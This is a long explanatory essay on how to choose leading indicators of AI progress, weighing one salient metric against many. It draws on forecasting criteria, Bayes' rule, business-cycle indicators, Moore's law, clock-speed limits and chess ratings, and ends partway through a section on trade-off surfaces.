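# Choosing leading indicators of AI progress: one salient indicator or many

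## What an indicator of AI progress is and who uses it

An indicator of AI progress is a measured quantity that people track to learn about a larger development they cannot measure directly. Examples include the number of AI chips a company has bought, a model's score on a set of mathematics problems, and the share of firms that pay for AI software. There are far more indicators than anyone can follow, so users have to choose which ones to watch and how many. These users include ministers deciding when to fund retraining, laboratories deciding when a model needs tighter security, and forecasters who have published a predicted date for an AI milestone.

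Forecasters distinguish an indicator from a target, which is what they want to predict. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues, 2020) treats an indicator as a variable with enough data to extend a trend, and calls for targets specific enough that people can later agree on whether they came about. Its model case is chess. In 1995, in the first edition of their AI textbook, Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig plotted the ratings of the best chess programs since 1965, extended the line and correctly predicted that a program would overtake Garry Kasparov in 1997. The ratings were the indicator, and a program overtaking Kasparov was the target. Most forecasts up to 2020 lacked such a clear target. They usually tried to predict general machine intelligence, and no metric existed for progress towards it.

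Many of the figures cited on AI progress come from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule that lets people compare AI systems. DualChem, a recent example, consists of 600 chemistry questions whose answers could be used for good or harm. Scale AI, a data and testing company, developed it with a US government centre for AI standards and released it in October 2026. According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, Scale tested roughly 30 frontier models (the most capable AI systems at a given date), and the best answered about 67% of the questions correctly.

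Few results of this kind become known outside specialist circles. A salient indicator is one that decision makers and the public know, remember and refer to, and in 2026 the clearest example is a chart from METR, a nonprofit of about 30 people in Berkeley. It plots the length of task that AI agents can finish, measured by how long a skilled person would need. The tasks cover only programming and AI research. The Star's *How do you measure an AI boom?*, a New York Times report from April 2026, describes Wall Street investors studying the chart closely and AI companies competing fiercely for higher scores on it. Optimists cite it as evidence that human-level AI is near, while people worried about safety see it as a sign of approaching catastrophe.

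### Leading, coincident and lagging

Economists sort indicators by when they move relative to the outcome of interest, and the same sorting works for AI. A leading indicator moves before the outcome does. For example, orders for AI chips rise well before the models trained on them appear. A coincident indicator moves with the outcome, as a programming benchmark score does when models get better at programming. A lagging indicator, such as national productivity statistics, moves afterwards. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) found that AI tools had made some workers more productive, but that the gains did not yet appear in the aggregate statistics. Language models largely drafted this RAND report, and RAND researchers checked and revised it.

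These labels depend on the outcome, so calling something a leading indicator is incomplete without naming what it leads. A benchmark score is a coincident indicator of what models can do this month, and it may be a leading indicator of what happens to employment in three years.

### From inputs to effects

The candidates also fall along a chain from inputs to capabilities to effects. The inputs to AI research are computing power (compute, for short), data, talent and money. These produce capabilities, which benchmark scores measure, and capabilities have effects such as adoption, revenue and changes in jobs. Epoch AI, the research group for which Burnham (2026) wrote *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer*, keeps separate public datasets on chip sales, data centres, models, capabilities, AI companies and polls about AI use, so a reader can follow the whole chain on one website. Stanford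 HAI's *The 2026 AI Index Report* (2026) covers more topics, with nine chapters that run from research and development to public opinion. According to Stanford HAI's *Inside the AI Index*, the institute's Digital Economy Lab also runs dashboards on how AI adoption is changing employment.

Numbers near the start of the chain tend to change earlier, but each is only loosely related to the next. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* has an example for each step. If algorithms keep improving at the upper end of current estimates, developers could match a given capability with 10 to 100 times less compute by 2030, so the same amount of compute would correspond to a much stronger model. Later in the chain, a score of 90% on a programming benchmark does not show that a model can build a working application.

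Which link deserves attention depends on the decision, so two ministers in the same cabinet could reasonably watch different indicators. Sarma and colleagues argue that security policy should follow demonstrated capabilities, because a model that can help design a dangerous pathogen is a problem from the day it exists, whether or not anyone sells it. They say labour policy can wait for observed displacement, wage changes and productivity shifts, but add that retraining programmes and benefit systems take years to set up, so a government that starts building them only when displacement appears in the data will be late. They also argue that research funding and infrastructure should go ahead whatever the indicators show.

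Governments have another reason to want their own indicators, because much of what they hear about AI comes from the companies that sell it. The OECD, which advises its member states on economic policy, has published trial indicators that compare AI and robotic capabilities with human skills, partly to let policymakers check technology leaders' claims independently.

Laboratories are often most concerned with how much of their own research AI now does. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) proposes metrics for this, which companies, governments and outside research organisations would each help develop. The quantity is hard to place in the chain because AI that does research is both an effect of past progress and an input to further progress. For that reason, Sarma and colleagues consider it the most relevant leading indicator of rapid capability gains. It is also among the hardest for outsiders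 to obtain, because the laboratories are best placed to track it and have competitive reasons to keep the figures private.

### Where the question came from

In *AI Governance*, an early statement of the problem, Dafoe (2018) of Oxford asked whether researchers could construct measures of performance "that either track or predict transformative capabilities" (in the terms above, coincident or leading indicators). He named compute, talent, data, insight and money as the likely key inputs, and wanted figures for each important company and country as well as for the field. He also wanted explicit models that predict progress from inputs, arguing that even a failed model would supply "hard evidence of our ignorance". An appendix to the research agenda lists criteria for good forecasting targets.

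In *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, Hernandez and Brown (2020) of OpenAI argued that measures of research progress could serve as leading indicators of AI's economic and social effects. Their own measure was the compute needed to train a system to a fixed level of performance. They expected economic data to be the eventual measure of AI's impact, but they thought research measures would move sooner. Personal computers, for example, reached more than half of US homes about 30 years after the information technology era began. Hernandez and Brown gave little evidence that research measures can predict economic and social effects. They cited studies of past basic research that suggest some ability to foresee a technology's effects 20 or 30 years ahead, but they did not test any AI measure against an economic series.

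In the same year, Gruetzemacher and colleagues asked specialists what the field of AI forecasting should work on. They used the Delphi technique, in which facilitators collect experts' answers, circulate a summary for comment and then ask for ratings. They invited 32 experts and 15 took part: five from academia, four from industry, four from nonprofits and two from government. Twelve of the 15 then scored the resulting questions from 1 to 5 for importance and for feasibility.

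| Question | Importance | Feasibility | People who rated it |
|---|---|---|---|
| What are the most useful indicators? | 4.10 | 3.89 | 8 |
| How do we assess the quality of a metric's signal? | 4.20 | 3.44 | 9 |
| How do we best evaluate overall AI progress? | 3.93 | 3.00 | 11 |
| How do we best validate forecasts of AI progress? | 4.62 | 3.84 | 8 |
| Average over all questions | 3.83 | 3.35 | |

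The study's participants gave the question of validating forecasts the highest importance score. They thought finding useful indicators was much more feasible than evaluating overall progress, which is what a single indicator would be used for. But they gave their highest feasibility score, 4.31, to the question of how to aggregate and report metrics, so their answers don't settle whether to use one indicator or many.

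These figures are weak evidence. Participants could skip questions, each row reflects the answers of a tiny group, and those answers vary enough that the difference between 4.10 and 3.93 is noise. Because of a clerical error, the scoring round also omitted the question of which forecasting targets matter most. The study records what a dozen people found worth asking in 2020, two years before ChatGPT, and is not evidence of how well today's indicators perform.

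### One number or many

One answer to the minister's question is to choose a single good number and make it widely known. People remember a single number, and a minister, an investor and a journalist who all use it can at least disagree about the same thing. Anyone can also extrapolate the trend and check later whether it held, as the semiconductor industry did for decades with Moore's law. A merged score such as the Epoch Capabilities Index, which Epoch AI estimates from many benchmarks, has the same appeal.

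Hernandez and Brown explain why the alternative is hard to use. Researchers report results as accuracy, game ratings, translation scores and other units that cannot be converted into one another. Even within one unit, equal steps can represent unequal gains. A rise in accuracy from 94.99% to 99.99% is much more impressive than a rise from 89% to 94%. Tests also stop being useful as AI systems improve. Systems took 15 years to reach human level on MNIST, a test of reading handwritten digits, seven years on ImageNet, which uses photographs, and nine months on GLUE, a set of language tasks. Soon after systems reach human level, a benchmark tends to reach saturation, meaning that the best systems score so near the maximum that it no longer separates them. Stanford HAI's *Technical Performance* (2026) describes evaluations that still cannot keep pace with the progress they were built to measure.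 A minister who receives forty such figures, half of them from tests close to saturation, may be unable to form any overall picture of AI progress.

The choice of a single indicator partly determines the conclusion. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) shows this for a question regulators care about, which is whether developers on a small fixed budget will catch up with the frontier. Better chips and algorithms help both these developers and frontier developers, but frontier developers also spend more every year, so their effective compute grows by a larger annual factor, b, than the factor a for the others. Suppose that error rates on some benchmark fall as a power of compute, and that at some date the cheap model errs on 10% of questions and the frontier model on 1%. The gap in accuracy is nine percentage points. By the time the cheap model has reached 1%, the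 frontier model is at 0.01%, and the gap has shrunk to about one point, so the cheap model appears to be catching up when progress is measured by accuracy.

If the error rate ε is instead counted in powers of ten, the frontier model was one power of ten ahead at the first date and two at the second. The gap in log(1/ε) after t years is proportional to t × log(b/a), which grows without limit. Only the metric has changed; the models and the benchmark are the same. Fogelson and colleagues prove that the gap eventually closes on every metric with an upper bound, provided performance never falls as compute rises. On an unbounded metric, under a mild condition on how it grows, the gap closes only if the metric rises more slowly than the logarithm of the logarithm of compute. These results hold in the limit and do not determine the size of the gap in any particular year. They still matter for policy,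 because regulators must deal with many capable actors if the gap closes and a few rich ones if it lasts. The right metric depends on what the user values. A bounded metric suits an engineer who wants fewer mistakes in each few hours' worth of code, and an unbounded one suits an engineer who wants to hand over ever longer tasks.

The other answer is to follow many indicators side by side. Sarma and colleagues argue that "triangulation across multiple imperfect signals matters more than any single, definitive metric." One reason is that no single indicator covers everything that matters. While METR's chart was climbing, METR also ran a randomised trial in which software developers were 19% slower when they used AI tools, though they believed the tools had made them about 20% faster. METR later estimated a speedup of about 20%. Someone who followed only the chart would have missed both results,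 which bear directly on how useful the tools were to the people using them.

Another reason to use several indicators is that every indicator will mislead at some point, and a second one helps if it misleads at a different time. If three indicators each mislead in one year out of five, for unrelated reasons, all three will mislead in the same year about once in 125 years. But three are hardly safer than one if they mislead for the same reason, for instance because developers tune their models to every public test.

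## What makes an indicator good

An appendix to Dafoe's 2018 agenda lists six criteria for forecasting targets, such as an AI system winning a major hacking contest by a stated year. The criteria are relevance, accuracy, clear specification, near-term uncertainty, near-term success that is informative about long-term success, and joint informativeness. Dafoe wanted each target to indicate something larger, so the criteria apply to any indicator once someone sets a level for it to reach. He does not test whether targets that meet the criteria lead to better forecasts. Gruetzemacher and colleagues recommended the list as a guideline in 2020 and warned that such targets remain very difficult to create.

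An indicator is relevant if it bears on an achievement that matters. Dafoe's examples are an economic capability that would threaten the jobs of a large group of people, security capabilities such as cyberattack or lie detection, and technical advances that would speed up the rest of AI research. Many published forecasting questions have little relevance in this sense. *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI*, an essay by a member of the forecasting group Samotsvety, cites a tournament on the forecasting site Metaculus that asked how many papers on language processing would appear on one preprint server between 2021 and 2030, and it is hard to name a decision that depends on the answer.

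An indicator is clearly specified if nobody will argue later about whether it reached its level. Under what the psychologist Philip Tetlock calls the clairvoyance test, someone who could see the future should be able to answer the question as written, without asking what it means. Compute per dollar is harder to specify than it looks, as the same essay shows. Engineers count operations at 64, 16 or 8 bits of precision, and some count a multiplication followed by an addition as one operation while others count two. It is also unclear how many dollars to count when a developer raises a billion from a chip company and a cloud company and pays it back to them for chips and data centres. Samotsvety defined a "leading lab" as one that, within the past two years, carried out a training run within a factor of 100 of the largest run up to that time. This definition is precise, but it is usable only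 as long as someone outside the labs knows how large the largest run was.

Dafoe also wants targets to be "epistemically temporally fractal", meaning that people who forecast them well over one year should also forecast them well over twenty. He expects this of near-term targets that depend on causes likely to keep operating. The essay gives two reasons to doubt that skill carries over. "Things will change more slowly than you think" is a good habit for one-year forecasts but may be a bad one for twenty-year forecasts. And if a catastrophe has a 2% chance each year, it takes 50 years on average to arrive, and until then a forecaster who says 0% has a better record than one who says 2%.

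The evidence on long-range forecasts is thin. According to the essay, Tetlock's early research found that experts' accuracy fell towards chance about five years out. A 2023 study of slow-moving variables in world politics found a Brier score of 0.07 at 25 years. (The Brier score is the average squared gap between forecast and outcome, so 0 is perfect and always saying 50% scores 0.25.) Expecting little change works best for slow-moving variables, so this result offers little reassurance about AI.

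### Accuracy and Bayes' rule

Dafoe gives a formal condition for accuracy. Let E be the occurrence or near occurrence of an important event, and let Y be the indicator reaching its threshold. An accurate indicator has P(Y | E) close to 1, so it rarely misses the event, and P(not Y | not E) close to 1, so it rarely gives a false alarm. For leading indicators, E has to include near occurrence, because otherwise a perfect early warning would count as a false alarm. Users therefore have to choose a time window, such as "the event happens within two years".

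Bayes' rule gives the probability of the event once the indicator has reached its level:

P(E | Y) = P(Y | E) × P(E) / [P(Y | E) × P(E) + P(Y | not E) × P(not E)]

Suppose a labour minister thinks there is a 20% chance that AI will displace many office workers within two years, and follows an indicator with a hit rate of 90%. If its false-alarm rate is 10%, a positive signal raises the probability to 0.18 / (0.18 + 0.08), or about 69%, which might justify funding a retraining programme. If the false-alarm rate is 50%, the signal raises it only to 0.18 / (0.18 + 0.40), or about 31%, so the minister learns rather little despite the high hit rate.

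False alarms do more damage when the event is less likely, because there are more occasions for them. If the prior is 2% instead of 20%, crossing the level on even the better indicator raises the probability only to about 16%. An indicator that stays below its level is easier to interpret. In the minister's case, the probability then falls from 20% to about 3% with the better indicator and about 5% with the worse one, so an indicator can be useful for ruling the event out even if its alarms are unreliable.

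In practice, the hard part is estimating the two rates. Economists can count how often a series turned before past recessions, but most of the AI events that governments worry about have never happened, so any figure for an indicator's hit rate on them is a judgement.

### How much a target can teach

Dafoe wants targets whose outcome is uncertain in the near term, and says that forecasters learn most when the probability is close to 50%. In information theory, learning that an event with probability p has happened conveys log₂(1/p) bits, where one bit is the information in the result of a fair coin toss. Before the result is known, the expected information is p × log₂(1/p) + (1 − p) × log₂(1/(1 − p)), which is highest when p is 50%.

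| Probability of reaching the target | Bits if reached | Bits if not reached | Expected bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 6.64 | 0.01 | 0.08 |
| 10% | 3.32 | 0.15 | 0.47 |
| 50% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 90% | 0.15 | 3.32 | 0.47 |

Forecasters would learn a great deal if someone reached a target they had given a 1% chance, but 99 times out of 100 no one reaches it and they learn almost nothing. About twelve unrelated targets at 1% provide as much expected information as one at 50%. Dafoe allows an exception when one person gives a target an intermediate probability and everyone else is confident about the outcome. That person should still want the target on the list, because the result will show who was right.

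These bits measure how much people learn about the target, which is only an upper limit on how much they learn about the event. A coin toss, for example, yields a full bit but no information about AI. In the minister's case, the indicator with many false alarms has a 58% chance of reaching its level, and the one with few has a 26% chance. The worse indicator is therefore more uncertain, at 0.98 bits against 0.83, but it carries only 0.09 bits about the displacement of office workers, against 0.36 for the better one. Near-term uncertainty can help people choose among accurate indicators, but it can't substitute for accuracy.

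Joint informativeness is how much information a set of targets provides as a whole. Three unrelated targets, each with a 50% chance of being met, provide three bits in total, but only one bit if they always succeed or fail together. Dafoe's clearest example of redundancy is a target that logically entails another, since a model that scores 80% on a test has also reached 70%. He suggests choosing targets that cover the different causal paths to an important achievement.

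### Criteria from economics and technological forecasting

Economists faced the same problem eighty years before Dafoe. Mitchell and Burns (1938), in *Statistical Indicators of Cyclical Revivals*, looked for signs that a recession was about to end. Their ideal indicator would cover at least half a century, turn a fixed interval before the economy (three months, "or better, six months"), and never move erratically. Its swings would be large enough to recognise, and its link to general business activity would give some confidence that it would behave in future as it had in the past. They examined 487 American series, found none that met the ideal, and chose the 71 that were tolerably consistent. The list was first tested within months. According to *The Forty-second Anniversary of the Leading Indicators*, a recovery began in June 1938 and first showed in the leading series that Mitchell and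 Burns had picked. This was only one success, but they had chosen the series before the recovery began.

*An Explicit Scoring System for Business Cycle Indicators* (Moore and Shiskin, 1967) scores indicators out of 100 using such criteria. The table lists its criteria and weights beside Dafoe's.

| What the user wants to know | Dafoe | Moore and Shiskin |
|---|---|---|
| Does it bear on something important? | Relevance | Economic significance (20%) |
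| Does it follow the outcome, without false alarms? | Accuracy | Conformity (20%) |
| Is the measurement sound and unambiguous? | Clear specification | Statistical adequacy (20%) |
| Does it lead or lag consistently? | | Timing (20%) |
| Do the figures come out promptly? | | Currency (10%) |
| Is a change of direction likely to be real? | | Smoothness (10%) |
| Is the near-term result still uncertain? | Near-term uncertainty | |
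| Does near-term forecasting skill carry over? | Near-term success informative about long-term success | |
| Do the indicators add to one another? | Joint informativeness | |

Moore and Shiskin's worked example is new orders for durable goods, such as machinery and cars, which scored 78. The average score was 62, and only four of 120 series reached 80. After allowing for the usual lead, they found that orders had risen in all nine expansions on record and fallen in all nine contractions. A series unrelated to the economy would get nine expansions right about once in 500 tries. But orders also fell during 1951, in the middle of an expansion, and that false alarm lowered the series' score. Orders turned down a median of eight months before the economy peaked, but the leads varied so much (a standard deviation of ten months) that the series got no points for consistent timing at peaks. A fall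 in orders was therefore a good reason to expect a recession but a poor guide to when it would start.

Moore and Shiskin do not score indicators on the length of their lead, because no single length is best. A warning 30 months ahead may come too early to plan a response, and one three months ahead may come too late. Indicators that lead by 24, 12 and 6 months can together show a downturn unfolding, and even a lagging indicator can confirm doubtful signals. An adviser on AI could likewise follow chip orders, benchmark scores and company adoption in turn.

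Smoothing an indicator delays its signal. Moore and Shiskin cite a study of 150 economic series in which the typical monthly change reflected the business cycle more than noise in only about a quarter of the series. Averaging over several months removes noise, but the average turns later than the raw data. Hiring in manufacturing, for example, usually turned four months before an employment series that was smoother and published sooner. Taking a three-month average of the hiring data and allowing for its later publication cut that lead to two months. AI records pose a similar problem. They jump when a developer releases a model and stay flat in between, so one flat quarter is weak evidence of a slowdown.

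A long record matters because a short one can mislead. Unemployment among married men appeared to lead downturns by 15 months, but that series began in 1954 and covered only two peaks, with leads of 19 and 11 months. The much longer series for total unemployment suggested a lead closer to four months. Few AI indicators have a record long enough to meet the standards economists used in 1938. Maintaining a long record can also mean keeping a flawed method, because improving the method breaks the comparison with earlier years. Statistical agencies face this choice, and so does anyone who repairs a faulty benchmark.

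The quality of the scores depends on the judgements behind them. Moore and Shiskin set the weights themselves, compared their final score to an examination grade, and did not simply choose the series with the highest scores. To check that the system would reject a meaningless series, they built one from random numbers and scored it from four different starting dates. It scored zero for conformity from all four dates and zero for timing from three.

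Technology forecasters add that an indicator should remain usable when the technical approach changes, a requirement economists had less need for. The textbook chapter *Technology Forecasting Methods* describes direct methods, which forecast measures of a technology's functional capacity, meaning how well it does its job. Light per watt is one such measure, and it can be used to compare an oil lamp, a filament bulb and an LED. Filament temperature applies only to the bulb, so a forecaster who followed it would have missed the LED. In AI, the error rate in transcribing speech applies to any system that transcribes speech, while a neural network's parameter count does not apply to a program built some other way. Chess ratings worked well as an indicator partly because they put Kasparov and every kind of program on one scale.

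### Salience and Goodhart's law

None of these lists includes salience, but it matters for public decisions. Even an accurate indicator will not affect a budget if nobody in the cabinet has heard of it. The National Academies' *Persistent Forecasting of Disruptive Technologies* (2010) argues that whether decision makers can act on a forecast is a better test of it than accuracy, partly because nobody can know beforehand whether a forecast is accurate. Moore and Shiskin saw that people relied more on figures that came out quickly. Retail sales and unemployment figures were prompt and weighed heavily in decisions. Corporate profits were at least as important to the business cycle, but the figures came out late and some analysts did not even write them down.

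Salience also changes the behaviour of the people whose work an indicator measures. Goodhart's law says that a statistical regularity tends to break down once people use it for control. The British economist Charles Goodhart was writing about monetary policy in the 1970s, but the law applies more widely. An indicator is useful because it usually moves with something more important. When money or prestige depends on the indicator, people look for the easiest way to raise it, which often leaves the important thing unchanged.

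In discussing accuracy, Dafoe warns that people may "game" an indicator by reaching it when the important event is not near, and that an indicator becomes noisy if it depends on whether a target happens to acquire symbolic importance for researchers. Even without cheating, a laboratory that trains a model on thousands of problems resembling those in a famous test may produce a model that is better at such problems and no better at anything else. Business-cycle statistics were less vulnerable to gaming because the thousands of manufacturers reporting their orders had little to gain from changing the national total. AI developers have much more to gain from a high score, and they often publish their own results.

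Gaming raises the false-alarm rate. If that rate goes from 10% to 50%, the minister's probability falls from 69% to 31%, even though the indicator still detects nine events out of ten. But the same pressure can make failure more informative. Suppose every laboratory tries so hard to pass a test that the hit rate rises to 99%, while half of all non-events still produce a pass. If nobody passes, the probability of the event falls from 20% to about 0.5%. The failure of every model on a famous benchmark is therefore good evidence that a capability is missing, while a high score is much weaker evidence that the capability has arrived.

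### Where the criteria conflict

Accuracy and near-term uncertainty conflict when the event is a rare catastrophe, the kind of event that worries people most. Suppose a catastrophe has a 1% chance of happening this year, and an indicator has a 50% chance of reaching its level. In 100 such years, the indicator would reach its level about 50 times and the catastrophe would happen about once. Even if the indicator always reaches its level when the catastrophe happens, reaching it raises the probability of catastrophe from 1% to only 2%. An accurate indicator of a rare event must rarely reach its level, so people learn little from it in most years.

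Watching for a single unlikely event gives forecasters little information, but a set of targets leading up to it can give them more. If each target has even odds once someone has reached the one before it, six or seven in a row lead to an event with a chance of about 1%, and forecasters learn something long before the end. The targets overlap, since reaching a later one implies reaching the earlier ones, so six of them together carry just under two bits of information, compared with six bits for six unrelated targets at even odds. Watching for the final event alone would give far less, about 0.08 bits. The method assumes that the targets lie on the path to the event, which is a judgement about how AI will develop.

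Relevance conflicts with clear specification. *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI* suggests asking whether particular lines of safety research will succeed, which would help funders, but says such questions may be harder to forecast well. The most relevant questions, such as whether AI will permanently disempower humanity, may be answered only when it is too late to use the answer.

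An indicator that people act on can also look inaccurate afterward. If a warning leads a government to prevent a disaster, the record shows a warning and no disaster, just as it would after a false alarm. Economists face a similar problem when a central bank responds to signs of recession, but they can study it over many business cycles. With a single AI event, nobody may ever find out whether the warning was right.

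Protecting an indicator against gaming also has drawbacks. Keeping test questions secret makes them harder to train on, but outsiders then have to trust whoever runs the test, and Dafoe wants results that the public can observe. Replacing a compromised test restores accuracy but loses the old test's historical record and the recognition it took years to build.

Most of these criteria apply to individual indicators, but joint informativeness and the coverage of several lead times that Moore and Shiskin recommend apply only to sets. *The 1966 List of Indicators* (Moore and Shiskin, 1967) groups its final selection first by timing and then by economic process, so that readers can see which stages and which parts of the economy each series covers. A whole set can also be salient. *The Leading Indicator Approach to Economic Forecasting* (Klein and Moore, 1982) describes the economists' set as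 widely used in the United States, with current figures published every month since 1961. An AI set could combine a few famous indicators with others too obscure for anyone to bother gaming. If the famous ones rose while related obscure ones stayed flat, analysts would have a reason to suspect gaming.

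## Technologies that one curve described well

For a few technologies, a single indicator has been enough for decades. Chip makers planned around the number of components on a chip, and chess players and chess programs share one rating scale. People who propose a single indicator of AI progress hope to repeat these successes, so it helps to know why they worked.

### Moore's law

In the early 1960s, Gordon Moore ran research at Fairchild Semiconductor, a Californian chip maker. According to The Technium, a blog by the technology writer Kevin Kelly, he recorded the number of transistors made, the cost of each, the number of pins, the speed of the logic and the number of components per wafer (the disc of silicon from which manufacturers cut chips). Only components per chip formed a smooth curve. Picking the smoothest of several series is risky because one may look smooth by luck, and Moore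 had only five data points, from 1959 to 1964, according to the Computer History Museum's *1965*. In *Lithography and the Future of Moore's Law*, Moore (1995) recalled that the first point was a single transistor, and that the points lay close to a straight line on a logarithmic plot, which he extended.

*Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits* (Moore, 1965) predicted how many components a chip would have when the cost per component was lowest. Moore explained that adding components at first lowers this cost, because they share the same silicon and packaging, but past some point more of the chips come out faulty and the cost rises again. In 1965 the cost per component was lowest at about 50 components. Moore wrote that this number had roughly doubled every year, saw no reason for the rate to change much for at least ten years, and predicted 65,000 components by 1975. IEEE Spectrum's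 *The Multiple Lives of Moore's Law* puts the chip that Fairchild was about to release in 1965 at roughly 64 components, and ten doublings of 64 give 65,536.

The industry achieved nine doublings, or growth of about 500-fold, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Silicon Valley's foundation stone* (2015), so the forecast was too high by a factor of about two. That is a good result for a ten-year extrapolation from five points. In 1975 Moore lowered the future rate to a doubling every two years (Computer History Museum, *Fairchild Semiconductor*), and the new rate held for much longer. Hernandez and Brown note that an iPhone 11, sold from 2019, has 8.5 billion transistors. Reaching that number from 64 took 27 doublings in 54 years.

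Expert judgement could do much worse than a single curve. The Technium quotes someone who had heard industry figures make forecasts on a panel. The panellist this person thought most perceptive hugely underestimated the number of logic gates, and the industry later reached a number that had sounded ridiculous when it was forecast.

The curve was regular partly because it combined several kinds of improvement. Mollick (2006) lists chip size, the width of the lines on the chip and technical cleverness among the factors that determine density, so a slow year for one of them need not slow the total. Danny Hernandez similarly said in episode *#78* of the 80,000 Hours podcast (Koehler, Wiblin and Harris, 2020) that many individual techniques improved, levelled off and gave way to others beneath the smooth curve.

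The curve also held because companies worked to keep it going. Lécuyer (2020), in *Driving Semiconductor Innovation*, describes how Moore used it at Fairchild and then at Intel, which he co-founded, to push engineers, sell chips and beat competitors. Intel could not stay on the curve alone because it relied on other companies for materials and manufacturing equipment. Moore and his associates therefore promoted Moore's law throughout the industry and organized national and later international roadmaps that fixed the direction and pace of development. An equipment maker that knew what density its customers would want in a few years could start developing the right machine early. Mollick likewise found that predictions based on the law became production goals, which reinforced the law.

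Moore's law remained a useful indicator even after the whole chip industry adopted it as a target, contrary to what Goodhart's law would suggest. This was probably because transistor counts were hard to raise without real progress. A chip maker gained little from doubling the number of transistors unless the chip worked and customers bought it. The curve does not show the large increase in effort needed to sustain it. Hernandez and Brown quote an economic study which found that doubling density every two years now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s.

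### When clock speed stopped rising

Our World in Data points out that the number of transistors on a chip matters to users because it affects the speed and cost of computing. For about forty years that effect was dependable, because smaller transistors were also faster and cheaper and used less power. Moore noted in 1965 that shrinking a circuit lets it run faster at the same power per unit area.

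Robert Dennard and colleagues at IBM worked out the rule in 1974. The power a transistor uses in switching is proportional to C × V² × f, where C is its capacitance (how much charge it stores per volt), V the voltage and f the number of switches per second. If engineers shrink every dimension by a factor k, capacitance falls by k, and they can lower the voltage and raise the frequency by the same factor. Each transistor's power and area then both fall by k², so the chip runs faster without getting hotter.

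In the early 2000s engineers reached the limit of this rule. At very low voltages a transistor leaks current even when it is off, so they could no longer reduce V much. If V stays fixed while the other quantities change as before, power per transistor stays the same and power per unit area (power density) grows by a factor of k². The usual k between chip generations is about 1.4, so power density doubles with each generation. Chips would soon have overheated, so designers largely stopped raising the frequency.

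Intel's fastest Pentium 4 ran at 3.8 gigahertz in late 2004 and had about 125 million transistors. Its successor in 2006, the Core 2 Duo, had 291 million transistors but ran at no more than 2.93 gigahertz at launch. In 2024, Intel's fastest desktop chip peaked at 6.2 gigahertz. If clock speed had doubled every two years from 2004, it would have reached about 3,900 gigahertz by then.

Designers can improve performance without raising clock speed by getting more work out of each cycle, but performance growth slowed too. According to Knowledge (XXG), a mirror of Wikipedia, single-core performance grew 52% a year from 1986 to 2003, 23% from 2003 to 2011 and 7% from 2011 to 2018. Performance doubles in about 20 months at 52% a year, and in about ten years at 7%. Designers used the extra transistors to add cores, which help only with work that programmers can split into parallel parts.

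An OECD essay by Kressel, in *The end of Moore's Law?*, concludes that computing has no reliable general metric of progress, because performance now changes along many parameters, including switching speed, memory and the speed of connections. Kressel thinks metrics for particular systems, such as smartphones or cloud services, are more likely to succeed. He also reports that the cost per transistor has begun to rise for the smallest designs, so the economic claim Moore made in 1965 no longer holds for them. Transistor counts have also become ambiguous. Our World in Data describes transistors per chip as doubling about every two years for more than half a century, while Kressel's industry sources expect transistor density to double only once in the next ten years. Both may be right, because a chip can gain transistors by getting bigger as well as denser.

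### Chess ratings

The chess rating system, devised by the physicist Arpad Elo, converts the difference between two ratings into an expected score, counting a win as 1 and a draw as one half:

E(A) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

If player A is rated 2,800 and player B 2,600, A's expected score is 1 / (1 + 10^−0.5), or 0.76. In a game without draws, this would be a 76% chance of winning. After each game, the players' ratings move in proportion to the difference between their actual and expected scores. With a multiplier of 10, A gains 2.4 points for winning and loses 7.6 for losing, so a rating that is too high soon falls toward the correct level. Item response theory, a method for combining test results, uses nearly the same formula.

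A difference of 200 Elo points means odds of about 3.2 to 1 in favor of the stronger player, anywhere on the scale. The formula implies that odds multiply. If A is 200 points above B, and B is 200 above C, then A should beat C at odds of 10 to 1, even if they have never met. This rule would fail badly in a game like rock-paper-scissors, where A can beat B, B can beat C and C can beat A. Individual chess players do worse against certain opponents than their ratings predict, but the rule holds well enough for one number per player to predict most results.

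A single rating describes chess skill well because being good at chess is nearly the same as winning games. A player needs calculation, opening knowledge, endgame technique and steady nerves, and could be strong in some and weak in others. But nobody has to decide how much each should count, because the results of games already reflect their combined effect. Most human skills have no comparable measure. For example, a programmer who solves twice as many test problems as a colleague is not necessarily twice as useful to an employer.

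Kasparov and the programs were rated on the same scale, so Russell and Norvig could make their forecast for 1997 without a further assumption about what a given rating would mean. IBM's Deep Blue beat Kasparov by 3½ games to 2½ in May 1997, having lost to him 4–2 the year before. The method deserves some credit, but getting the exact year right took luck. A score of 3½ out of 6 corresponds to a lead of about 60 rating points, and six games leave an uncertainty of roughly 100 points either way. A slightly different result in one or two games would have made the forecast wrong by a year or more.

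The rating has become less informative since then. The best programs now make so few mistakes that they mostly draw with one another, so tournament organisers start games from unbalanced positions to find out which is stronger. Gruetzemacher and colleagues warn that it is often hard to separate signal from noise when using games to measure AI progress in general. Deep Blue played chess at world-champion level but could do nothing else, so its rating was a poor guide to progress elsewhere in AI.

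### Machines with several performance parameters

Most machines have no single result, like the outcome of a chess game, that combines their qualities. Aircraft designers, for example, trade speed against load. Around 1970, technological forecasters began to measure such machines with trade-off surfaces, also called state-of-the-art surfaces. Dodson (1970), in *A General Approach to Measurement of the State of the Art and Technological Advance*, proposed plotting each machine as a point, with one axis for each performance parameter, and fitting a surface (a curve, if there are two parameters) through the best machines of a given date.

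Suppose that in some year the best cargo aircraft lie on the curve

(payload / 100 tonnes)² + (speed / 1,000 km/h)² = 1

One level of aircraft technology can be represented by the curve (p/100)² + (s/1,000)² = 1, where p is payload in tonnes and s is speed in km/h. Aircraft that carry 60 tonnes at 800 km/h, 80 tonnes at 600 km/h or 90 tonnes at 436 km/h all lie on this curve. Someone who tracked only payload would report a 50% gain from the first aircraft to the third, although the designers had only traded speed for payload. A new model that carries 72 tonnes at 960 km/h is beyond the curve, since it carries 20% more than the first aircraft and flies 20% faster.

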